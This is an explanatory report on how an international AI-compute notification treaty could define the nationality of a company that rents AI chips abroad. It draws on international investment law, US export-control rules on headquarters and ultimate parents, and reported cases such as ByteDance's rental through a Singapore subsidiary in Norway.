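# Defining the nationality of an AI compute customer for treaty notification

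## Why a notification must say whose company is renting

An AI compute customer is a company that rents computing power, or "compute," for artificial intelligence. Its nationality is the state to which a rule assigns it. Compute comes from specialized processors called AI chips, which run by the thousand in data centers. A compute provider sells access to the chips. The provider and the customer often come from different countries, and the data center may be in a third.

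Governments care about the customer's nationality because a company needs large amounts of compute to train the most capable AI models. States could keep track of who has that compute by notifying one another when a company rents a great deal of it abroad. Each notice would have to name the customer's state, which could be the state that registered the company, the state from which its managers run it, or the state of its owners. These are the same for a purely domestic firm but often differ for companies that rent chips across borders.

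### How a company rents chips in another country

A provider buys chips and installs them in a data center. The customer signs a contract to use a certain number of chips for some months or years, and the provider issues login credentials. The customer's engineers can then work from anywhere. They upload data and code, start a training run and download the result as a file. This lets a Chinese company that cannot legally buy a leading Nvidia processor use one that stays outside China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains.

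A single rental can involve several countries. In Glomfjord, in northern Norway, the British provider Nscale has a data center with 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale's filings for its New York share listing include a $105 million loan agreement to finance the chips. The agreement refers to a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., of Singapore. According to the Financial Times, Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and used the Norwegian site to reach chips that ByteDance could not buy in China. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) puts Spring's share of Nscale's 2025 revenue at 73 percent. Neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus names ByteDance, and the link to China rests on the newspaper's reporting,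 which also described the arrangement as legal.

If a treaty body logged every AI chip that crossed a border, its entry for Glomfjord would correctly show processors arriving in Norway for a British company's data center. That entry would stay the same if Nscale dropped Spring and rented the same machines to a Norwegian university. A shipment record shows where a chip went and who took delivery, but not which customers rent it over the following years.

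The leases are large enough for this to matter. Tencent, another Chinese technology group, has leased about 100,000 advanced chips in several South-East Asian data centers from the American company Oracle for five years, at about $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent also plans to lease capacity in Indonesia with about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that ByteDance is leasing in Iceland as well as Norway.

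Export control law has the same gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, built its powers around the movement of physical goods, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. When BIS investigators began a review in August 2026, they listed the countries where smugglers moved chips on into China separately from those where Chinese firms used chips remotely. Only the smuggling was clearly illegal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chip controls work as intended only if restricted parties cannot get equivalent compute through the cloud, which the controls alone do not ensure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) found that US export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. That changed on November 19,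 when a BIS rule began to require licenses for chips destined for data centers that serve Chinese customers on a large scale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said remote computing in third countries must not become a way around the limits on shipping chips.

### What a notification is, and whether any treaty requires one

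Here, a notification is a notice about a transfer that one state gives to other treaty parties or to a body set up by the treaty. It does not by itself forbid the transfer, unlike a license, which a company must obtain before going ahead. This difference affects how precise a definition of nationality needs to be. If an official names the wrong state in a license decision, a legitimate customer may lose its chips. The same error in a notification misleads its readers but does not stop the rental.

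No treaty in force requires states to notify one another of compute rentals. The diplomatic texts of 2026 closest to the subject are two declarations and a treaty founding an organization. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). The Dutch government classes the other November text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), as a diplomatic statement. Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization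 in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

Proposals for future AI treaties go further, but much of what states would record is still hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the sending and receiving states coordinate the routing, custody and receipt of chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with locating and monitoring chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) comes closer to covering customers, because it would require large users of compute to declare their use as well as any clusters they own. Someone would still have to decide which state each declaring company belongs to.

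The closest existing equivalent to such a notice is a US export licensing requirement. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published in the Federal Register, certain applicants for chip export licenses must list remote end users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered in one of them. The applicant submits this list to the agency deciding on its license, and no other state receives it.

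Under a treaty, the notification would probably come from the state where the data center stands or from the provider's home state, since both have authority over the provider. Most of the form would be easy to fill in, including the number of chips, their location and the length of the rental. For Glomfjord, the hard part would be naming the customer's state, because "Singapore" would match the contract but "China" would match the ownership that the Financial Times reported. If officials always followed the contract, and enough Chinese groups rented through Singapore companies, the treaty's records would show a city-state of about six million people as one of the world's largest consumers of AI compute, and would show very little for China.

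### Parents, subsidiaries and companies that stand in for others

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. A company can sign contracts and owe money in its own name, so a contract with Spring need not mention ByteDance. A parent company owns or controls another company, called its subsidiary, usually by holding most of the subsidiary's shares. Subsidiaries can have their own subsidiaries, so several companies in several countries may lie between the name on a contract and the ultimate parent. Large groups have hundreds of subsidiaries for ordinary reasons of tax, hiring, liability or local licensing.

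A joint venture is a company that two or more otherwise independent firms own and run together. It may effectively have no single parent, because the partners often arrange things so that none of them can decide alone.

The visible holder may also be acting for someone else. A nominee is a person or company that holds shares, or an office such as a directorship, in its own name on another's behalf. Many nominees are lawful (brokers hold shares this way for ordinary investors), but a register that lists the nominee will not show the person behind it. A front company presents itself as independent while acting for a hidden principal. The principal may own it through nominees, or may own none of it and direct it through a private agreement or money.

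An outsider can easily confuse a front company with a subsidiary that has an unfamiliar name. In the Nscale papers, Spring looks like any small Singapore firm, but the company the Financial Times describes is a subsidiary. The two differ in how they respond when a provider asks who owns them. A subsidiary can name its parent and carry on with its business, but a front company would defeat its purpose by doing so.

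### Five demands on a nationality test

A nationality test is a rule that assigns a customer to a state based on facts about the customer. Such a rule is easy to write, but its usefulness for notification depends on five things.

The definition of nationality has to give an answer for every customer. Some customers will be joint ventures with equal partners from two countries, and others will be companies with twenty shareholders, none of whom holds a large stake. A rule based on the majority owner's state gives no answer in either case, so the official completing the notification has to leave the entry blank or improvise. Naming two states might be acceptable if the treaty provided for it in advance.

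The provider must be able to apply the nationality test. Governments are not present when cloud contracts are made, so the first person to classify a customer will be someone in the provider's sales or compliance office, working from a registration certificate, some payment details and whatever the customer has chosen to disclose. "Know your customer" rules have long required banks to establish who a client is before serving it, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is one of several proposals to extend these rules to large compute providers. Such checks can give a compliance officer more documents, but not the investigative powers of an intelligence service. If the test depends on secret facts, the provider will in practice have to rely on what the customer says about itself.

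The state that sends a notice and the state that receives it must assign the customer the same nationality. If they don't, the recipient may reject the notice or file it under the wrong country. Two states may also report the same rental. If Norway reported the Glomfjord contract as Singaporean and Britain reported it as Chinese, a treaty body could easily count two customers. To classify customers consistently, officials in both countries need facts they can look up and wording they interpret the same way. They may interpret "headquarters" differently, for example, because some rules use it to mean the head office a company declares and others use it to mean the place where its managers make decisions.

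The test of nationality should be hard to game. A customer that dislikes its nationality will look for the easiest change that gives it another, so the test's designers should estimate what the customer would have to give up. Filing a form is easy, but moving several hundred engineers is expensive, and most companies would refuse at any price to give a stranger real power over the budget. Customers have less reason to disguise themselves under a notification regime than under a ban, because they will get their chips anyway. But a company may still want to hide the size of its training runs from competitors, or from a government that could later turn notices into restrictions.

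Lastly, the test should track who really uses the compute, because that is what the other states want to know. This will be the hardest requirement for any test of corporate nationality to meet, since a contract identifies the buyer, who may not be the user. Dina reports that Tencent's executives have said their new compute would first train the company's Hunyuan models and then run them, and that Tencent's cloud business could later rent it out. If Tencent does so, it will still be Oracle's customer, but anyone could be using the compute.

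These demands conflict. Facts that a provider can check quickly, such as an entry in a public register, also tend to be quick for a customer to change. Facts more closely tied to actual use, such as who gives the engineers their instructions, are harder to see from outside and easier for two governments to dispute. A treaty's drafters will therefore have to choose which failures to accept. Comparing how the tests classify the same customer can help them choose.

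### An invented customer: Meridian

Meridian Pte Ltd is invented, and so are all its shareholders. It wants to rent AI chips from a provider abroad.

Meridian's founders registered it in Singapore ("Pte Ltd" marks a private limited company there), and its board meets in Singapore. Managers in Shenzhen, in southern China, direct its budget and its engineers. Three shareholders own it:

| Shareholder | Direct share of Meridian |
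|---|---|
| The Shenzhen firm | 10 percent |
| Investco, a Singapore company | 60 percent |
| A Malaysian fund | 30 percent |

The Shenzhen firm owns half of Investco, and a Singaporean individual owns the other half. The Shenzhen firm also appoints Meridian's chief executive and can veto Meridian's budget.

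## Place of incorporation

The simplest nationality test assigns a customer to its place of incorporation, the state under whose law its founders registered it. A compliance officer at the provider asks for the customer's registration certificate, notes which country's registry issued it, and checks that it is genuine by looking up the company's number in the registry's online records. The officer then enters that country on the notification form. This takes a few minutes if the registry is public, and an official abroad who repeats the check should get the same answer.

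The test also assigns a nationality to evenly split joint ventures and companies with scattered shareholdings, which a majority-owner rule can't classify. A treaty would need a few conventions for registries that don't belong to a sovereign state, so that a Delaware company counts as American and a Hong Kong company as Chinese, but these would be easy to write.

The weakness of this test is that founders can choose to register a company in a country without moving anyone there. International lawyers were arguing about how much weight to give that choice long before AI compute could be rented.

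### Why international law starts from registration

Much of the older law concerns diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim against another state over harm to one of its nationals. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911. By the 1930s its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and the bankruptcy trustees later sold the business to a new Spanish company. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, arguing that Belgians held 88 percent of the shares.

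The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that, under the traditional rule, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law the company was formed and where it has its registered office (its official address). That state was Canada, which had pressed Spain on the company's behalf for several years and then stopped. The judges did not think this entitled Belgium to step in.

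The Court reasoned partly that a company has its own rights, so someone who wrongs it may cost the shareholders money without infringing their rights. The judges also had practical worries, which bear more directly on notification. If shareholders' governments could claim, the Court saw no fair way to distinguish a 1 percent owner from a 90 percent owner, so a single share might allow another state to claim. Shares in international companies also change hands constantly, so the list of possible claimants would keep changing.

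In this case, Belgium and Spain disagreed about who the shareholders were. Large blocks of shares had been put in the names of American nominees to protect them if Germany invaded Belgium. Belgium said its nationals were still the real owners, while Spain said the nominees were the true shareholders. The International Court of Justice never had to settle the point because it relied on the nationality of the company, not its shareholders. Similarly, a compliance officer who relies on the registration certificate doesn't have to determine who owns the customer.

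Some of this reasoning applies poorly to notification. Competing claims are a serious problem for a state that may have to pay compensation, since it could settle with one government and then face a claim from another. Notifying two governments about the same customer would do much less harm, provided the treaty body didn't count the rental twice. The Court also thought it fair that founders who register a company abroad for tax or other advantages should risk their adopted state not defending them. A compute customer that registers abroad to keep its home state out of the records runs no comparable risk.

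Barcelona Traction had ties to Canada beyond its incorporation there. It had kept its registered office, accounts and share register in Canada for over fifty years, and its board had met there for many of them. The judges called this connection close and permanent. They acknowledged that some states protected a company only if its managers or most of its owners were also from that state, but found that states did not generally accept such a requirement. They also recognized that courts sometimes disregard a company's separate existence, or "lift the veil," to prevent fraud or stop someone evading a legal obligation. They did not have to decide how to treat a company whose only tie to a country was its registration there.

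### Article 9 and the company that is run from elsewhere

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, took up that case in Article 9 of its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006). A company normally has the nationality of the state where it was incorporated. It takes another state's nationality instead if it meets all of these conditions:

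- Nationals of another state or states control it.
- It has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
- Its seat of management and its financial control are both in the same other state.

A company that fails any one condition keeps its original nationality. For instance, a Singapore company remains Singaporean if its managers work in China but its financial control lies in Malaysia. The Commission wanted to avoid the competing claims that had worried the Court, so it allowed only one state to qualify at a time. It was also wary of requiring a real connection in every case. A United Nations record of its debates describes a dispute over an earlier draft's phrase "or some similar connection," which seemed to imply that a company needed a genuine link to any state that protected it. The final article omits the phrase.

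Article 9 would treat a Singapore shell company as Chinese if it did no business in Singapore and the Chinese group that owned it managed and financed it from Beijing. The article is a useful model for a notification treaty because an official who rejects the state of registration can use it to determine which state to record instead. The draft articles do not bind any state as a treaty, but drafters could borrow the wording.

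Adopting the exception would create some difficulties. A customer could escape it by doing some real business where it is registered, or by moving either its management or its financial control to a third country. The compliance officer would also need to know who controls the company, what it does, where its managers are based and who controls its finances. A registration certificate contains little or none of this information, so the exception would remove a major advantage of using place of incorporation, which is that the officer needs only the certificate.

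### A Lithuanian company with Ukrainian owners

Without such an exception, the incorporation test can produce results that look absurd to the state on the other side, as it has several times under investment treaties. In these treaties, governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and usually let those investors bring claims before arbitrators, so the treaty has to define who counts as the other state's investor.

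Two Ukrainians owned 99 percent of Tokios Tokelės, a publishing and printing company in Vilnius. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), a case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the company complained that Ukrainian officials had harassed its Ukrainian subsidiary with tax investigations and seized the subsidiary's documents because of a book it had published in 2002 that was favorable to the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. Ukraine argued that the company was Lithuanian only on paper, and that Ukrainian citizens were using it to take their own government to international arbitration.

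Two of the three arbitrators ruled that Tokios Tokelės was Lithuanian. The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania covered "any entity established in the territory" of Lithuania under Lithuanian law, and the company's registration papers showed that it met this definition. The company appeared to do real business in Lithuania, but the majority considered this irrelevant. The majority also noted that the two governments had used a control test elsewhere in the treaty, to cover companies from third countries that their nationals controlled, and reasoned that they could also have written one to exclude Lithuanian companies with Ukrainian owners if they had wanted to.

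The ICSID majority considered lifting the corporate veil but found no abuse that would justify it. The founders had set up the business six years before the treaty took effect, so they could hardly have done it to gain access to arbitration. The majority added that a test based on the company's seat would have given the same result, since the official papers all gave an address in Vilnius.

The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, wrote a *Dissenting Opinion*. He accepted that nobody had acted improperly, but objected that governments had created ICSID for disputes between states and foreign investors, and this dispute was between Ukraine and Ukrainians who had invested Ukrainian money. Weil thought company law could follow whatever structure a business chose on questions such as who owed its debts, but in a mechanism that involved states, "economic and political reality is to prevail over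 legal structure." He warned that governments might otherwise be reluctant to join the system.

Weil's argument suits a notification treaty rather well, since the parties would want to know who really has the compute. But Weil did not want tribunals to look behind every company for its real owners. He thought this case was easy because nobody disputed who owned Tokios Tokelės, whereas a compute provider may have to rely on what a customer says about its own ownership. The majority seems right about how to read the treaty between Lithuania and Ukraine. Weil gives better advice to someone still writing a treaty, because arbitrators may refuse to add an exception that the drafters left out.

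### Denying treaty benefits to shell companies

Many governments have added an exception to their treaties, called a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to a company that foreigners control and that has no substantial business activities where it is registered. The 1994 investment treaty between the United States and Ukraine has one, as does the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers investment in energy. Under such a clause, foreign founders can't rely on registration alone and must do substantial business in the country whose nationality they want for their company.

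It is uncertain how much business a company must do where it is incorporated before it can rely on that nationality. IISD's *Pac Rim v. El Salvador* (2018) describes a mining dispute in which a Nevada company with a Canadian owner brought a claim under a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Most investment treaties, including that one, do not define "substantial business activity", so the tribunal looked at what the company did in the United States. It found a passive entity "more akin to a shell company with no geographical location" and refused to hear the claim under the agreement. It also suggested that an ordinary holding company might qualify.

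Amto, another claimant, did pass. *Award is publicly released in failed Energy Charter Treaty claim* (Vis-Dunbar, 2008) describes it as an investment company in Riga, owned by a Liechtenstein holding company and controlled by a Russian. Ukraine tried to deny it the benefits of the Energy Charter Treaty, but the arbitrators decided that its Latvian office and small permanent staff were enough. Lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges note that tribunals have regularly asked whether a company's activity is material, which it can be without being large.

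By that standard, a company that rents someone else's chips could probably qualify with very few people. For example, a Chinese group could set up a Singapore subsidiary to lease compute for the group's engineers elsewhere. The subsidiary would have a lease worth tens of millions of dollars, pay its bills from a Singapore bank account and charge the group a fee. Its five employees would negotiate with providers and manage the contracts. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, less than 1 percent of the $105 million loan for the chips at Glomfjord. All of this could be genuine, and the employees would do useful work, but they would have no say in which models the engineers trained.

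A group that already has a large Singapore office could do it even more cheaply, by moving a few employment contracts to the subsidiary. Drafters could respond by asking where the people who use the compute work. That would be harder to fake, but the test would then largely measure something other than registration.

The clause can also exclude a company from a treaty without giving it another nationality. This matters little in arbitration, where a tribunal only has to decide whether the company may use the treaty, but an official filling in a notification has to name a state. A provider could not wait for the kind of inquiry that tribunals conduct either. Pac Rim filed its claim in April 2009, and the decision on the trade agreement came in June 2012.

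### Chinese groups with Cayman Islands parents

An obvious fix is to use the place where the subsidiary's parent was incorporated. For several of China's largest technology groups, that is the Cayman Islands. Tencent's announcements to the Hong Kong stock exchange describe it as "Incorporated in the Cayman Islands with limited liability." Alibaba's annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission give the same jurisdiction. ByteDance's 2024 court petition against the American law on TikTok identified the group's parent, ByteDance Ltd., as a Cayman company.

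The groups adopted this structure for reasons unrelated to AI chips. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, but the groups' founders wanted foreign capital and often a listing in New York or Hong Kong. A Cayman company can sell shares to foreign investors while controlling the restricted Chinese businesses through contracts. The Cayman Islands also levy no corporate income tax, and international investors are familiar with their company law, which derives from English law.

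If ByteDance owns Spring, as the Financial Times reported, the incorporation test gives "Singapore" for the company that signed the Glomfjord contract and "Cayman Islands" for the parent. The second answer may be less helpful, because many American investment funds are also Cayman companies. The Cayman Islands are also a British overseas territory, not a state. If the treaty assigned territories to the states responsible for them, which works well enough for Delaware and Hong Kong, ByteDance and Tencent would be classified as British. The treaty could list the Cayman Islands separately, but the notice would still not show that the group was run from China.

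### The price of a new nationality

Registering a new company costs little. Singapore's companies registry has long charged S$315, or roughly US$250, to approve a name and register a company online, and it usually handles a simple application within a day or two. Foreign founders need a local filing agent and at least one director who lives in Singapore. Service firms supply both, along with an address, typically for a few thousand dollars a year. An existing company may not need a new subsidiary, because Singapore has allowed qualifying foreign companies to transfer their registration there since 2017.

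At these prices, a group could form a separate company for every lease. Ten leases would then appear in the treaty's records as leases to ten unrelated Singapore customers. If the treaty required notices only above a certain number of chips, each lease might fall below the limit. The group could do this without lying to anyone and with no noticeable effect on its engineers' work.

For Meridian, the provider's officer would look at the certificate of incorporation and write "Singapore." The Shenzhen firm's right to appoint the chief executive and veto the budget would not change that, nor would the Malaysian fund's 30 percent stake. If the founders had registered Meridian in Kuala Lumpur, the officer would write "Malaysia," even though the same managers in Shenzhen would be directing the same engineers.

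Article 9 would probably also classify Meridian as Singaporean. To record its nationality as Chinese, an official would have to show that both its seat of management and its financial control were in China. Meridian could reply that its board meets in Singapore and that a Singapore company holds 60 percent of its shares.

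## Headquarters and ultimate parent in the US chip rules

American officials first encountered the problem of foreign subsidiaries in chip sales. A Chinese group that could not import a leading processor could register a company in Malaysia and have it place the order. In response, BIS has since November 2023 required a license to export advanced chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," China or certain other places, regardless of where the company is incorporated or operates.

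An exporter applying this formula starts with the buyer. If managers run the buyer from China, the exporter needs a license and can stop there. Otherwise, the exporter follows the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent and finds out where that company has its headquarters. People can disagree about where a headquarters is, but many cases are clear, such as Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen.

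### The rule of October 2023

The first broad controls on AI chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in October 2022, depended mainly on the chips' destination. A supplier needed a license to ship them to Shenzhen, but generally not to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. BIS added the headquarters formula a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. The formula applies to Country Group D:5, the list in US export rules of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules add Macau and treat Hong Kong as part of China.

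The formula's effect varied by country. The 2023 rule required a license for any buyer in the United Arab Emirates, but BIS presumed approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. In Malaysia, the formula alone determined whether a buyer needed a license, and most buyers did not. A Malaysian university could order the chips without a license, while a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent needed one.

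The same rule created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which resembles treaty notification. It let an exporter sell some chips below the top data center class without a license if the exporter first notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 740* applies the exception to buyers in D:5 countries and Macau, and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there, "wherever located." So exporters have already used a headquarters test to decide which customers to report to a government. But BIS could respond to a notice by requiring a license, which a treaty body could not do.

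Companies complained to BIS that its 2022 controls were too complicated. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that everyone else would either break the rules unknowingly or turn away lawful customers to be safe. BIS disagreed, though it simplified some of the text. The headquarters formula is short, but difficulties come from the facts an exporter needs to apply it and, in 2025, from where BIS had put it in the regulations.

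### How the requirement came into doubt

In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful AI chips. Because the new requirement would also cover the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups, BIS folded its existing requirement for those subsidiaries into it, as the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. This moved the subsidiary requirement from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6.

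The Diffusion Rule had made the older license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries part of a worldwide requirement for the most powerful chips. This change seemed minor until May 2025, when the Trump administration's BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which did not appear for eighteen months. Exporters then had to work out whether the older requirement still applied. A cautious lawyer would have said that it did, because BIS had given up only what was new in the Diffusion Rule. A bolder one could have replied that BIS had promised not to enforce the worldwide requirement, which now included the older one, so a Chinese group's Malaysian company could buy the most powerful chips without a license. The next tier of chips was not in doubt, because BIS had left the requirement for those chips where it was.

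BIS appeared to take the cautious view. In a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), it kept a presumption of denial for exports to companies located outside D:5 countries and Macau but with a headquarters or parent company inside them. BIS would have had little reason to keep this presumption if those companies no longer needed licenses.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, decided that the press release was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) say the decision added to the confusion, but they consider its practical effect small because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

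On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed licenses to sell the top class of chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The agency reasoned that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise of non-enforcement had never covered it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a direct response to industry confusion about subsidiaries abroad.

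The guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing chips that had already arrived, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt observe that BIS did not define "bona fide." BIS also directed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests that officials thought some of the past year's sales might have been illegal.

BIS's interpretation seems the better one, given what it had published in January. But the agency took a year to state it plainly, and exporters had some excuse for being unsure. Treaty drafters could avoid similar confusion by defining nationality in its own article. The definition would then survive if the parties suspended or rewrote an obligation that used it.

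### What overseas subsidiaries bought in the meantime

The number of chips that went to Chinese groups' foreign subsidiaries during that year is uncertain. The only public estimate comes from a Reuters story, which appears in Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. In it, one chip industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) repeats the figure and also credits Reuters.

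Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) attributes the same estimate to a source of the South China Morning Post. The wording is so close that the source is probably the same person, so this is probably not independent confirmation. The article's headline refers to chips but its text refers to servers, a large difference because an AI server commonly holds eight chips. The Reuters version refers to chips.

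So the figure is one unnamed person's estimate, with no published method. Reuters was also cautious. Its report, carried by Aaj News as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), describes a "potential loophole" that "may have led" companies to export chips to the subsidiaries.

The other evidence is circumstantial. Purchases by subsidiaries could help explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but companies from other countries were also building data centers there, and shipment figures do not identify a buyer's parent. An anonymous paper that circulated in Washington shortly before the guidance warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened," but this shows little beyond the writer's concern.

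An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. That makes it less likely that Nvidia itself knowingly sold large numbers of chips to Chinese subsidiaries without licenses. However, many Nvidia chips reach data centers through server makers and resellers, which may not have received such a letter. AMD, which makes competing chips, did not respond to Reuters.

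A figure of hundreds of thousands of chips is plausible, since Tencent's reported lease from Oracle alone involves about 100,000, but it is too weak to base a policy on. A year was long enough for large purchases. When companies complained in 2023 that BIS had introduced its first chip controls too abruptly, the agency replied that even a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

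A notification system would have been useful here even if it had stopped no sales. If suppliers had reported the ultimate parent of every large buyer, officials could have added up the notices instead of relying on a source in the supply chain.

### From buying chips to renting them

The May 2026 guidance dealt with companies that acquired chips, but it did not settle how the rules applied when a Chinese group rented them in someone else's data center, as ByteDance reportedly did in Norway. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Exporters therefore had little reason to check where a data center's customers were headquartered, although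 they had good reason to check this for its owner.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the formula to compute customers through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the "remote access rule." BIS issued the rule but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule's central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24.

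BIS still regulates the movement of chips, so the Chinese customer does not apply for anything. The license requirement falls on whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country. That supplier needs a license if:

- the shipment contains advanced AI chips, or equipment built around them;
- the chips are for a data center that will provide compute, directly or indirectly, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau;
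- the amount of compute exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance; and
- the supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by never asking who the data center's customers are. But a seller who makes reasonable inquiries and receives a convincing lie may well lack knowledge, so the requirement depends partly on what a supplier can discover. The rule also requires due diligence, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau.

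Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord come to almost seven times the threshold.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together because a provider could otherwise try to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that share only an owner do not seem to qualify, so the owner has a reason to keep them technically separate.

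A notification treaty with a threshold would need a similar rule for buildings, and another for groups that split their leases among many companies. If ten Singapore subsidiaries of one Beijing group each rented 100 B200s, officials could add up the leases of every customer with the same ultimate parent and count 1,000 chips for one group. Identifying the ultimate parent is therefore useful even to a treaty body that doesn't much care about nationality.

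The remote access rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data center first serves a Norwegian university and later switches to a Chinese group above the threshold, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must then obtain a license. This applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. A treaty would need a comparable provision, since a notice that was correct when the chips arrived can become wrong when a new customer takes over the machines or when a group from another country buys the existing customer.

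Data centers that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions," which would affect later chip shipments. BIS will consider license applications case by case, a more lenient approach than the presumption of denial in its January 2026 policy on exporting chips to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary. The status of older arrangements is less clear. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about past data center deployments with Chinese remote users "contestable."

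A supplier needs no license under this provision for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show someone. BIS did not think these posed the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. It also means that two rentals by the same customer in the same building can be treated differently. The customer's headquarters is the same for both, so the provider has to know what the customer is running. In a notification system, the parties could add a line to the form for the declared use without changing how they determine the customer's nationality.

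### What the ultimate-parent clause repairs

The ultimate-parent clause fixes the weakness of place of incorporation as a test. If ByteDance owns Spring, the Singapore company that signed the Glomfjord contract, Spring counts as Chinese under the rule. Putting five more Singapore companies between ByteDance and Spring would not change that.

The formula also covers Chinese groups, such as ByteDance, whose ultimate parent is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from elsewhere. Officials look at where the parent has its headquarters instead of where it is registered.

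BIS has used the same idea for companies that design their own chips and pay a factory to make them. Tolomia reports that after the May 2026 guidance, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC no longer had to take extra care to check whether its customers were shell companies for Chinese firms. The November rule tightened the checks on chip factories. According to Morrison Foerster, how a designer can now satisfy them depends partly on where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

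All of this assumes that the customer has a parent. For a wholly owned subsidiary, the parent is obvious. But a company run from Singapore might be owned 40 percent by a Chinese group and 30 percent each by two unrelated investors. The Chinese group is the largest shareholder, but the other two can outvote it. If "parent" means a majority owner, this company has none, and officials can judge its nationality only by its Singapore headquarters.

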